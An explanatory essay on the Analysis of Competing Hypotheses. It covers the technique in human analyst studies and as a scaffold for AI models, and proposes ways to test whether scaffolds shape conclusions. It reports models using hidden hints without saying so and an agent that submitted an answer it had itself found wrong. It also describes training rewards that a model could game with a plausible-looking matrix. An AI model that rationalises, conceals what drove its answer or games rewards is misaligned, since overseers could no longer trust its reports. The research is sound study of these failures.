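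The ACH group's matrices began to lose influence when the analysts added up the scores. Only five people followed the instruction to count just the evidence against each tribe. Nineteen combined the evidence for and against, and one counted only the evidence in favour. Dhami and colleagues think combining both was the better strategy because it discards less information. They also point out that the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up all the scores, which departs from Heuer's rule. In an earlier study they cite, US Army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

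The matrix lost influence again at the final conclusion. Dhami and colleagues coded nine of the 25 ACH users as inconsistent because their reported conclusion did not match the judgments in the revised matrix they drew after removing or reordering evidence. An analyst could depart from a bad matrix and be right, and Dhami and colleagues don't report whether the nine were more or less accurate than the others. They also don't explain how they coded people whose matrix ended in a tie, so some of the nine may only have broken a tie. Of the 25 ACH users, 20 tied at least two tribes in their ranking, compared with 3 of 16 controls.

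Still, these nine people filled in the matrix and then reached a conclusion that it didn't support. Anyone who saw only the matrix would have misunderstood how they decided. Designs that calculate an AI system's conclusion by formula rule out this particular mismatch.

The perfect match between the 16 controls' scores and their conclusions does not show that the scores came first. The controls had devised their own ways of scoring, and someone who already favours a tribe can choose a scoring method that favours it too.

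Many analysts also scored individual cells carelessly. Only one ACH user applied the scoring rule consistently across the evidence, compared with four of the nine controls whose scoring could be checked. Across both groups, four of the five consistent scorers chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 inconsistent ones. Dhami and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but they used a test designed for paired observations, and five people are too few to show that consistency improves accuracy.

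### Better ratings of the evidence, but no better answers

On the last page of the questionnaire, everyone rated how useful each trait was for identifying the captive's tribe. Mandel and colleagues compared these ratings with probability gain, which is how much knowing a trait raises the chance of naming the right tribe. Without evidence, the best guess about any inhabitant is Dengo, which is right 45% of the time. Knowing the inhabitant's age raises this to 58.5%, because the best guess is still Dengo for someone under 40 but Bango for someone older. Age therefore has a probability gain of 13.5 percentage points. Social media use has a gain of zero, because no answer about it makes another tribe a better guess than Dengo.

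The ACH users' ratings correlated with probability gain at 0.68 on average, compared with only 0.17 for the controls. This was by far the clearest benefit of ACH in the experiment, and it makes sense because the technique required users to compare the tribes on every item and then sort the items by diagnosticity.

The benefit did not extend to the answers. Among the controls, people with better usefulness ratings also tended to give more accurate probabilities (the correlation between rating quality and error size was −0.42). Among the ACH users, there was almost no relation (−0.10). Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that ACH directs analysts' attention row by row, from one item of evidence to the next, and leaves them with only a crude sum for combining what they have learned about each hypothesis.

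There are other possible explanations. The ACH users' ratings were nearly all fairly good, while the controls' ranged from good to useless, and a correlation is harder to detect among people who differ little. The margins of error around the two correlations also overlap widely, so the underlying correlations may not differ. Mandel and colleagues hadn't predicted the result and say someone should try to reproduce it.

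Even perfect usefulness ratings would not have solved the task, because knowing how informative each trait is in general doesn't show which tribe the combined evidence favors. Speaking Zimban, one of the local languages, and having a political affiliation are the most useful traits after age and religion, with a gain of about 11 points each. But the captive speaks Zimban and has no political affiliation, and these two answers cancel out exactly, since in every tribe one has a probability of 75% and the other 25%.

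### How far off the probabilities were

The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. Mandel and colleagues measured error as the average distance between these probabilities and the Bayesian ones. The error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from ACH reducing the error by 2 points to increasing it by 11.

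This makes a large benefit on this task unlikely, but it does not establish harm. Mandel and colleagues go further, writing that analysts working without ACH performed better. They calculate that a randomly chosen ACH user would be less accurate than a randomly chosen control 62% of the time. If the true difference were that large, an experiment would need around 80 people in each group to have a good chance of confirming it. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), a later review of six experiments, similarly concluded that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit for the quality of judgment and may harm it, though parts of it might help.

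Both groups did badly. They beat simulated random answers, which had an error of 0.33, but someone who ignored all the evidence and wrote 25% for every tribe would have had an error of only 0.13.

Much of the analysts' error came from probabilities that didn't add up. The captive belongs to exactly one tribe, so the probabilities for the four tribes should total 100%. They averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the control group. But when the same people judged whether he came from a hostile tribe (Acanda or Conda) or a friendly one (Bango or Dengo), the two groups' totals were 95% and 98%, respectively. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect, in which people assign more probability to a set of possibilities when they judge its members one by one. Totals that were too high accounted for 73% of the ACH group's error and 50% of the control group's, a statistically significant difference.

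Mandel and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the hypotheses with the correct one, because a defender of ACH could argue that the technique is for ranking hypotheses, not for producing exact probabilities. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation, the ACH group averaged 0.29 and the control group 0.24, again with no significant difference.

The more serious objection is that the task was artificial. Real analysts rarely have a complete list of hypotheses, exact percentages and a source who can't lie. Both papers answer that if ACH doesn't help with a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a messy one, but there are two reasons it might. Heuer designed ACH partly to loosen people's attachment to an answer they already believe, and analysts had no prior belief about which tribe an imaginary captive belonged to. The task also gave them the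 numbers for a proper calculation, which ACH is a poor substitute for, while much intelligence work provides no such numbers. Karvetski and Mandel later found no benefit with unreliable evidence either, but their graffiti cases were also invented.

The fifty analysts were also mostly beginners, with half a day's training in the technique. They all came from one organisation and worked alone on a single problem. Experienced users might follow the steps more faithfully, but on this problem that could easily have led to a four-way tie.

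### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Mandel and colleagues then tried to improve the answers without asking the analysts to reason any differently. Their first method, coherentization, replaces a set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability with the closest set that obeys them. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. These add up to 1.2, which is 0.2 too much. The closest set that adds up to 1 takes an equal share of the excess, 0.05, from each figure:

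(0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3) → (0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.25)

"Closest" here means the smallest geometric distance, which is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. Here that distance is √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.1, which also measures how incoherent the original answers were. If subtracting equal shares would make a figure negative, a computer has to search for the closest permissible set instead.

Coherentization cut the average error for all fifty analysts by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. It helped the ACH group more, since their totals had been further off, and the gap between the groups shrank to about 0.01. Any disadvantage the ACH users had in accuracy came almost entirely from giving every tribe too much probability. An even simpler correction, dividing each figure by the total, brought the error down to 0.13.

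Neither correction can supply knowledge the analysts lacked. In a further check, the psychologist Jon Baron took each analyst's four figures, corrected them by division and shuffled them among the tribes. The shuffled answers had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.13 for the real ones. The analysts' numbers were in a sensible range, but which tribe each number was assigned to made surprisingly little difference to the error.

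The second method averaged the corrected probabilities of several analysts. Averaging all fifty reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original 0.23. Most of the gain came from the first few analysts, and adding a fourth or fifth to a group of three brought no significant improvement.

Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random answers reduced error by a comparable amount, so the reduction alone is not evidence of the wisdom of crowds. Random errors cancel out, so the average of many random answers approaches 25% for each tribe, which is already a fairly good answer on this task. But as groups grew larger, the analysts' averaged figures also ranked the tribes more accurately, while the averaged random answers did not. So the analysts did know something about the captive's tribe, but each individual's answer was too noisy to show it clearly.

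The researchers also tried giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities were more coherent, but this did slightly worse than a plain average. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski, Mandel and two colleagues had improved on plain averaging by up to 30% by adjusting and weighting forecasts in this way. Mandel and colleagues think the tasks explain the difference. The earlier task drew on general knowledge, so more coherent answers may have reflected greater knowledge, whereas the tribe task gave everyone the same information. Collins, Mandel, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) later found support for coherence weighting, but also found that it sometimes reduced accuracy, especially in its most extreme forms.

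## First test: compare AI conclusions with and without the scaffold

An experimenter can give the same language model the same question many times, with and without a scaffold, and see whether the conclusion changes. Earlier attempts don't influence later ones as long as nothing carries over between sessions. Most experiments on human analysts compare different people, because someone who has already worked through a case will remember it.

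The basic measure is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the conclusion differs between two conditions. Comparing the scaffold with nothing at all isn't enough, since extra text can change a model's answers even when it is meaningless filler. A fair test gives the same model the same questions and evidence in four conditions:

- no scaffold, where the model simply answers
- free reasoning, where the model reasons however it likes, at about the length of the scaffold's output, and then answers
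- a placebo scaffold, which is a form of similar length and look that lacks the working part of the scaffold
- the real scaffold

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) includes a version of the free-reasoning condition, a prompt that only asks the model to think step by step. This is a middle option between the bare question and a heavily constrained prompt. The instruction doesn't fix the length, so the experimenter also has to set a target length and check that the model met it.

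The placebo takes more thought to design. For the outage matrix, it could keep the rows, columns and final-answer line, but have the model copy a few words of the evidence into each cell instead of scoring it. If the real matrix does no better, the scoring adds nothing. A placebo for testing the aggregation rule would instead keep the scores and leave out the ACH rule for choosing a hypothesis.

Each condition also needs several runs. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently between runs. Setting the randomness to zero reduces this variation but often doesn't remove it.

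### An invented example with 200 questions

Suppose a model answers 200 questions like the outage case, each with one right answer. One run without the scaffold serves as the reference, and the experimenter compares one further run in each condition with it:

| Condition | Answers that differ from the reference run | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| No scaffold, run again | 16 | 8% |
| Free reasoning of equal length | 20 | 10% |
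| Placebo scaffold | 20 | 10% |
| Real scaffold | 22 | 11% |

With the scaffold, 11% of the model's conclusions differed from the reference run. But 8% differed when the experimenter changed nothing, and 10% differed with extra writing of any kind, so comparing only the scaffold and reference runs would overstate the scaffold's effect. That leaves 1 percentage point, or two questions, that might be due to scoring the evidence. With 200 questions and one run of each condition, even the 3-point gap between 8% and 11% could easily be chance.

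More runs give firmer figures, and they also reveal how much the scaffold's own answers vary. For a single question, let p be the share of runs without the scaffold that give a particular answer, and q the share of runs with it. Adding up over all the possible answers, on average:

flip rate between the conditions − mean flip rate within them = ½ Σ (p − q)²

The right-hand side is 0 only when both conditions give every answer equally often. It is 1 when each condition always gives the same answer and the two answers differ. Suppose repeated runs confirm the 8% and the 11%, and two scaffold runs give different answers to 6% of questions. The mean within the conditions is then 7%, and the excess is 4 points, the same as if eight of the 200 answers had switched outright. If two scaffold runs give different answers to 12% of questions, the mean is 10% and the excess is only 1 point.

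The experimenter should also compare the scaffold directly with the placebo. Each could change about 20 answers, but not the same ones, and the table would not show this.

The AI may still have relied on the matrix for the 178 unchanged answers, so these results do not show that the scaffold played no role in its reasoning. Only editing the scaffold's structure can show whether it did.

Of the 22 answers that changed, 12 went from wrong to right, 7 from right to wrong and 3 from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy rose by five answers, or 2.5 percentage points. If the scaffold had no effect on accuracy, each of the 19 answers that switched between right and wrong would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur about 36% of the time. The split would have to be at least 15 to 4 to meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

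### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

The choice of questions can determine the result. ACH is meant to help when a wrong answer looks right at first. Suppose only 20 of the 200 questions have such an answer, and the scaffold corrects the AI on half of them. Those 10 changes would be hard to distinguish from the 16 that would happen even without the scaffold. If all 200 questions had a tempting wrong answer, the same scaffold would correct 100.

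To tempt the model to blame an attack, the outage question could describe the logins from an unknown address at length and mention only in passing that every failed machine had received the update. The experimenter should then check that the unaided model tends to blame an attack. If the question is only weakly misleading, a capable model may have as little bias to correct as the law students did.

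The set also needs questions in which the tempting answer is right, such as a case where the suspicious logins really did cause the outage. A scaffold that only made a model distrust its first idea would do badly on these questions, but very well on a set in which the tempting answer was always wrong.

### Three models in two agent loops

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of AI agents on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required forming and testing hypotheses, such as working out which metal ions are in a solution. Each of the three base models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) ran in two scaffolds.

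They then fitted a statistical model to predict how often each combination would succeed. The base model's reasoning ability, which they estimated from separate sets of questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance. The domain and scope of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that scaffold engineering alone can't fix how these agents reason.

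That conclusion goes well beyond what they compared, because both scaffolds are ordinary agent loops. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests in a single stream of text. In the other loop, it sends its tool requests in a structured format. Neither loop makes the model list hypotheses or score evidence against them, so we can't infer the effect of ACH from the 1.5%. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that they left out planners, debates between agents and other elaborate designs.

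The shares of variance attributed to models and scaffolds also depend on which ones are compared. If three models differ greatly in ability and two scaffolds are similar, the models will account for much of the variation in success and the scaffolds for little. The proportions could be reversed if the models were closely matched and the scaffolds very different.

Even these two loops differ greatly on some tasks, though their average difference is small. On a task of placing a molecule on a catalyst's surface, GPT-OSS-120B never succeeded with ReAct and always succeeded with structured requests. On the middle level of the ion task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.46 with ReAct and 0.22 with structured requests. The statistical model gives each scaffold one effect for all three base models, so it can't represent a loop that helps one model and hinders another. Formatting probably explains much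 of GPT-OSS-120B's trouble, since 41% of its runs contained malformed output.

The team also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the reasoning steps in the ReAct runs and the links between them. In 68% of these traces, the agent gathered evidence and didn't use it. It stated a hypothesis without testing it in 53%, and revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26%. One agent, trying to identify a molecule, simulated the spectrum of its favoured candidate. The simulation showed six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. The agent wrote that the candidate was therefore wrong, then submitted it anyway and attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation.

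The 68% means that the agent ignored evidence at least once during a task, according to Science News (*AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*), so even a long run with a single unused result counts. The rate was about 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o but 35% for GPT-OSS-120B, even though Claude was the most successful of the three. Claude also made the most tool calls, which gave it more results to leave unused. Some results don't need a follow-up, and the rate was higher on procedural tasks (82%) than on tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%).

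In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents part of the reasoning from an earlier run and let them continue. On a procedural task, building a machine-learning model to predict a material's properties, one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate. On three harder kinds of task, including identifying ions and molecules, the success rate rose only when agents received all but the last step or two of a successful run.

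The team treats this as an extreme form of scaffolding that failed to repair the reasoning. But a nearly complete run often contains most of the answer, so the late gains may come from copying it, and the early steps may have been the easy ones. Failed runs provide better evidence. When agents on the ion and molecule tasks received nearly all of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less, so their conclusions clearly depended on the reasoning they received, even when it was wrong.

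The newest of the three base models dates from September 2025, and current models are considerably stronger. Starace compared scaffolds using the later Claude Opus 4.7 and found much larger differences between them.

### ACH as a prompt and as a training target

*AgentCDM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested a scaffold based on ACH. Several agents independently answer a multiple-choice question, and a deciding agent reads their answers and chooses a final one. With a plain prompt, the deciding agent just gives a verdict. With the ACH prompt, it works through a version of Heuer's steps that also has it review the matrix for bias and try to refute its own choice.

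Before any training, the team compared the two prompts with the same model answering and deciding. The benchmarks were MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the harder MMLU-Pro, and a set of difficult science questions called ARC-Challenge. The figures are percentages of right answers with the plain prompt and then with ACH:

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 70.6 → 74.2 | 48.3 → 48.8 | 88.8 → 89.4 |
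| Llama-3-8B | 65.2 → 68.4 | 40.8 → 42.3 | 72.4 → 77.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.9 → 61.2 | 31.7 → 31.5 | 61.2 → 66.8 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 72.1 → 76.2 | 51.1 → 53.4 | 85.6 → 88.8 |
| GPT-4 | 85.7 → 83.8 | 71.2 → 64.2 | 91.5 → 92.0 |

ACH raised accuracy by about 2 points overall, and in 12 of the 15 comparisons. But GPT-4, the strongest model, lost 7 points on MMLU-Pro. Mistral had the largest gain, 10 points on MMLU, but it had scored 59.4% when it answered alone. The plain deciding prompt had lowered its accuracy, and ACH mostly reversed that drop.

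The ACH prompt is much more elaborate than a request for a verdict, and the team didn't compare it with a placebo or with free reasoning of equal length. The gains might therefore come from making small models write more before choosing. The questions also come from exams, and the "evidence" is mostly other agents' arguments, so they don't test how well a model weighs reports about an event.

The larger gains came from training. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and learns to produce more of the kinds that score well. The model used the full ACH prompt in the first stage, and a simplified prompt gradually replaced it in the second. As the deciding agent, the trained model averaged 77.5% across the three benchmarks, compared with 74.5% for a reasoning model of the same size that used the ACH prompt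 without this training.

To find out what each stage contributed, the team removed them one at a time:

| Version | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 72.6 | 52.5 | 89.0 |
| First stage only | 68.1 | 49.4 | 84.0 |
| Second stage only | 71.5 | 52.1 | 89.7 |
| Both stages | 78.5 | 65.2 | 96.0 |

Training with the full ACH scaffold alone left the model 3 to 5 points below the plain prompt. The second stage alone made almost no difference, yet the two together produced a gain of nearly 13 points on MMLU-Pro. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the first stage teaches the model structured reasoning and the second lets it apply that reasoning flexibly. The ARC-Challenge figure is doubtful, though, because elsewhere the paper gives 89.5% for the system trained and tested on that benchmark, which would put it level with the plain prompt.

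The reward makes the role of ACH harder to judge. In the first stage, the model earned points for a correct answer, for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers, and for following the ACH protocol, which a program checked by matching patterns in the text. In the second stage, the program instead measured how close the reasoning was in meaning to the text of the protocol.

A model could earn these ACH points by filling in a matrix that looked right but had arbitrary scores, and earn the accuracy points by finding the right answer some other way. The reward didn't require the answer to follow from the matrix, so training could improve accuracy even if the matrix had no effect on the answer. The ablations don't rule this out, because none of them kept both stages while replacing ACH with a different format. If a model trained to write a placebo form did equally well, the improvement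 would be due to the accuracy reward and the gradual change of prompt.

### Twelve techniques for generating hypotheses

A scaffold might help a model think of possibilities even if it doesn't help the model choose between them. *Before the Action* tested this on 988 cases, drawn from sources such as accident reports, company filings and scientific papers with the conclusions removed. Fifteen models proposed hypotheses for each case, once in a single pass and once with a library of 12 structured analytic techniques, including ACH, brainstorming and chronologies. The models chose which techniques to use and in what order. Another model compared the results in pairs, and the researchers turned its judgments into ratings, much the way chess organisations rate players.

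The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60. Of the fifteen models, nine improved and six got worse, and the average change was almost zero. Stronger models were as likely to benefit as weaker ones.

The researchers attribute some of the losses to models that produced rich analyses but then dropped most of the ideas from their final list. That can't fully explain Claude Opus 4.6's result, because its performance fell most on the scientific cases, which asked for only one hypothesis. Kimi K2.5 improved most on the finance and accident cases, which allowed several hypotheses.

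The judging model assessed the quality of the hypotheses, including how well the evidence supported them and how much they differed from each other, but not whether they were correct. Its overall ranking agreed closely with that of human experts, though much less closely in biomedicine. The benchmark doesn't rank the techniques against one another, so it can't show whether ACH helped more than brainstorming. Because the techniques were compared with a single pass, any gain could come from the additional work.

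The effect of a simpler scaffold also varied between models. *Humains-Junior* (2025) tested one standard prompt on four models and found that factual accuracy rose by 11.8 points for GPT-4o, 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but fell by 0.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test used only 100 questions, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, a developer who switches to a new base model has good reason to repeat the comparison.

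### Prompts for better forecasts

Forecasting is a useful test because we can later check the forecasts against what happened, and the model can't have memorised the answer. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, using 100 questions about events in late 2024. The control prompt asked only for a probability. The others added an instruction, such as to start from how often similar events happen or to list pros and cons.

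The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23. These are some of the changes relative to the control:

| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
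|---|---|
| Think in frequencies (out of 100 similar cases) | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Repeat the question first | −0.006 |
| Take a deep breath | −0.005 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Avoid anchoring | +0.001 |
| Avoid round numbers | +0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 |

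Only the last two differed significantly from the control in the main analysis, and both made the forecasts worse. A simpler analysis, which ignored that many forecasts concerned the same questions, found small benefits from frequencies and base rates. The prompts to repeat the question and take a deep breath are rough placebos because neither tells the model how to reason about the event. The best structured prompts beat them by less than 0.01, well within the margin of error.

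The Bayesian prompt changed the models' conclusions. Forecasts made with it averaged 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. The models became more confident without being better informed, and the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on six models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. In the main analysis, no prompt produced significantly better forecasts than the control, and only one produced significantly worse ones, by 0.023. That prompt was a scaffold written by superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It had the model give initial odds, think of two or three related statements, work out new odds assuming each was true, and then settle on a final figure.

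All six models date from 2024. Each answered every question only once per prompt, so the researchers couldn't measure variation between runs. The prompts against bias also had no particular bias to correct, because the questions contained no planted anchor or misleading cue, and the researchers measured accuracy rather than bias. A prompt could make a model less susceptible to such cues and still show no benefit here. Testing for that effect would require adding cues deliberately, as *Intelligence Without Integrity* did with its hints about the desired result.

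A scaffold can also change the form of an answer without changing its accuracy, so the result of this test depends on which is measured. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had models forecast football matches, giving either the score or the probabilities first. The Brier scores differed by only 0.0008, with a margin of error narrow enough to exclude a difference of 0.005. But when the probabilities came first, the share of 1–1 predictions was 4 percentage points higher, even though the models rated draws as slightly less likely.

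AuditForecast, introduced in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026), is the clearest success among the forecasting scaffolds. The agent picks a suitable quantitative model, looks up the data the model needs and runs code to get a starting probability. It then lists developments that the model leaves out and estimates how much each should shift the odds. A fixed formula produces the final forecast.

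With GPT-5.4 as the base model, AuditForecast scored 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compared with 0.134 for an ordinary search agent (lower is better). On questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, it scored 0.087 against 0.103. It also beat the search agent on a third benchmark. Two other base models showed gains too, though one of those gains was tiny.

These results are good evidence that a scaffold can improve accuracy, but it's harder to tell which part of this scaffold caused the improvement. AuditForecast differs from the search agent in the data it looks for, its use of a quantitative model and the way it arrives at a probability. When Cao and colleagues left out the adjustments for recent developments, the forecasts got worse in every setting, so those adjustments evidently helped. This doesn't show how much the formula contributed. A further condition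 could test that by having an agent gather the same data, calculate the same starting probability and list the same developments, but choose the final number freely.

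## Second test: change the structure and see whether the conclusion follows

When a model's conclusion agrees with its matrix, the matrix may have led to the conclusion, or an early suspicion may have shaped both. Collecting more examples won't show which happened, because the matrix and the conclusion would agree in either case.

An experimenter can find out whether the scores affect the conclusion by changing some of them by hand, leaving everything else alone, and having the model generate its conclusion again. The model's early guess can't have produced the new scores, so if the conclusion changes with them, the scores must have caused the change.

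### Reversing one row of the matrix

Row E3 of the outage matrix recorded that only updated machines failed. The experimenter reverses it, so that machines without the update failed too. This counts strongly against a faulty update and slightly in favour of the other two causes:

| Evidence | H1: attack | H2: faulty update | H3: hardware fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: the outage began minutes after an update | −1 | +2 | 0 |
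| E2: logins from an unknown address | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| E3, reversed: machines without the update failed too | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| E4: no data left the network | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum of the negative scores** | **−2** | **−3** | **−1** |

Under the ACH rule, the preferred hypothesis changes from H2 to H3. Only the matrix has changed, and the original reports about the outage are still in the model's context.

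In a hypothetical run, the model draws 100 conclusions from the original matrix and 100 from the edited one. It names H3 in 5 of the original trials and 30 of the edited ones, so the edit raised H3's share by 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The matrix therefore had some influence, but far less than the 95-point increase that full reliance would have produced.

Two further conditions make the 25 percent easier to interpret. One is an edit that shouldn't change the conclusion, such as changing H1's score on E4 from −1 to −2. The sums become −4, −1 and −3, so H2 still wins. If the model abandons H2 about as often after this edit as after the reversal, it is probably reacting to any change to the table, regardless of the scores.

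In the other condition, a new session of the model receives only the finished matrix, without the reports. If the new session names H3 from the edited matrix in 95 of 100 trials, the model can evidently apply the ACH rule. The original session's 30 out of 100 would then suggest that it relied more on the reports, or on its own first idea, than on the matrix. If the new session also names H3 only 30 times, the model may be bad at following the rule.

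A fresh model can also check an unedited matrix. If it attributes the outage to the update when the original session attributed it to an attack, the original conclusion probably didn't come from the scores, as was the case for nine of the UK analysts who used ACH. The experimenter should replace the hypothesis names with neutral labels, since a model might attribute outages to updates whatever the table contains. Agreement is weaker evidence because it shows only that the matrix could support the conclusion, and the original session may still have reached it some other way.

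### Early experiments on written reasoning

Most experiments of this kind have altered a model's chain of thought, not a matrix. They began with a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always in the same position, such as option B. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

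This showed that an explanation can omit a cause of the answer, but not whether the written reasoning had any effect of its own. To find out, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model in four ways:

- They cut it short after each sentence and asked for an answer at that point.
- They had another model insert a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there and answer.
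- They had a model that couldn't see the question paraphrase the opening sentences, in case the exact wording carried hidden information.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, in case the extra length alone was helping.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures correctly to get 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The mistake led it to a wrong answer, even though the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%.

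Paraphrasing made almost no difference to accuracy, and dots gave no improvement, although Brauer and colleagues later found newer models that do benefit from dots. The effects of cutting and of inserted mistakes depended heavily on the task. Lanham and colleagues summarised them in a score that is 0 if the answer never changes and rises the more often it does:

| Task | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
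|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% → 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

The full reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, compared with less than 10% on the school science questions. But relying on the reasoning didn't always improve accuracy much. The model relied on its reasoning more on the logic questions than on any other task except algebra, yet its accuracy on them rose by only one percentage point.

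### Hints that models use without saying so

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic returned to Turpin's question in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using models trained to reason at length before answering. They added hints about the answer to exam questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

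*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another told the model it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model explain the difference.

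These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the professor's opinion, the rate was 53.9%. With a second method, which began by searching for telltale phrases, it was 97.3%. A model can mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided its answer.

Young also ran each question only once per condition, so some models would have switched to the hinted answer by chance and had nothing to acknowledge. This matters most for weak hints. The claim about an earlier conversation changed relatively few answers and had the lowest acknowledgment rate of the text hints, 35.5%.

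An unmentioned hint may bypass the written reasoning altogether, or it may change what the model writes, which then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated these routes by swapping reasoning between hinted and plain versions of a question. Each effect is a change in the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hinted question, plain reasoning) − p(plain question, plain reasoning)

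indirect effect = p(plain question, hinted reasoning) − p(plain question, plain reasoning)

Suppose the probability is 10% with the plain question and plain reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping the plain reasoning raises it to 25%, a direct effect of 15 points. Keeping the plain question but using reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint raises it to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points. In this example, the hint works mostly through the reasoning.

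With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models and on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. When a tag in the question's metadata gave the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. Results for a larger reasoning model, Qwen 3 32B, were mixed, and with the metadata tag its reasoning made the hinted answer less likely. Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because it can still reflect how the model reached its answer.

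That is a good reply to the claim that such reasoning is decorative, but it doesn't rule out rationalization. A hint that works through the reasoning is like the doctored matrix, where the conclusion follows from scores that someone has adjusted to favour an attack. The same swap would work on a scaffold. An experimenter could have a model fill in one matrix after being told that management suspects an attack and another without that cue, then exchange the matrices and see whether the conclusion changes with the cue or with the matrix.

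*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs* went further by writing the influence directly into the model's reasoning.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that fragments inserted into a model's reasoning influenced its outputs, but that models didn't acknowledge the influence. One inserted fragment told the model to avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name.

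### Necessary steps and sufficient steps

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao and colleagues tested single steps using a true-thinking score, which averages two shifts in the model's confidence. The shift with the earlier steps intact measures necessity, and the shift with those steps altered measures sufficiency.

Row E3 of the original outage matrix is both necessary and sufficient for H2 to win. Without it, H2 ties with H3. With E3 alone, the negative sums are −1, 0 and −2, so H2 wins. Now suppose a second monitoring log contains the same evidence, and the model adds it as row E5 with the same scores. Removing either row still leaves H2 in front, so neither is necessary, although each is sufficient. A test that checks only necessity would wrongly classify both rows as decorative.

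Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define the terms differently:

- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that supplying a whole chain of reasoning would turn a wrong answer into a right one.
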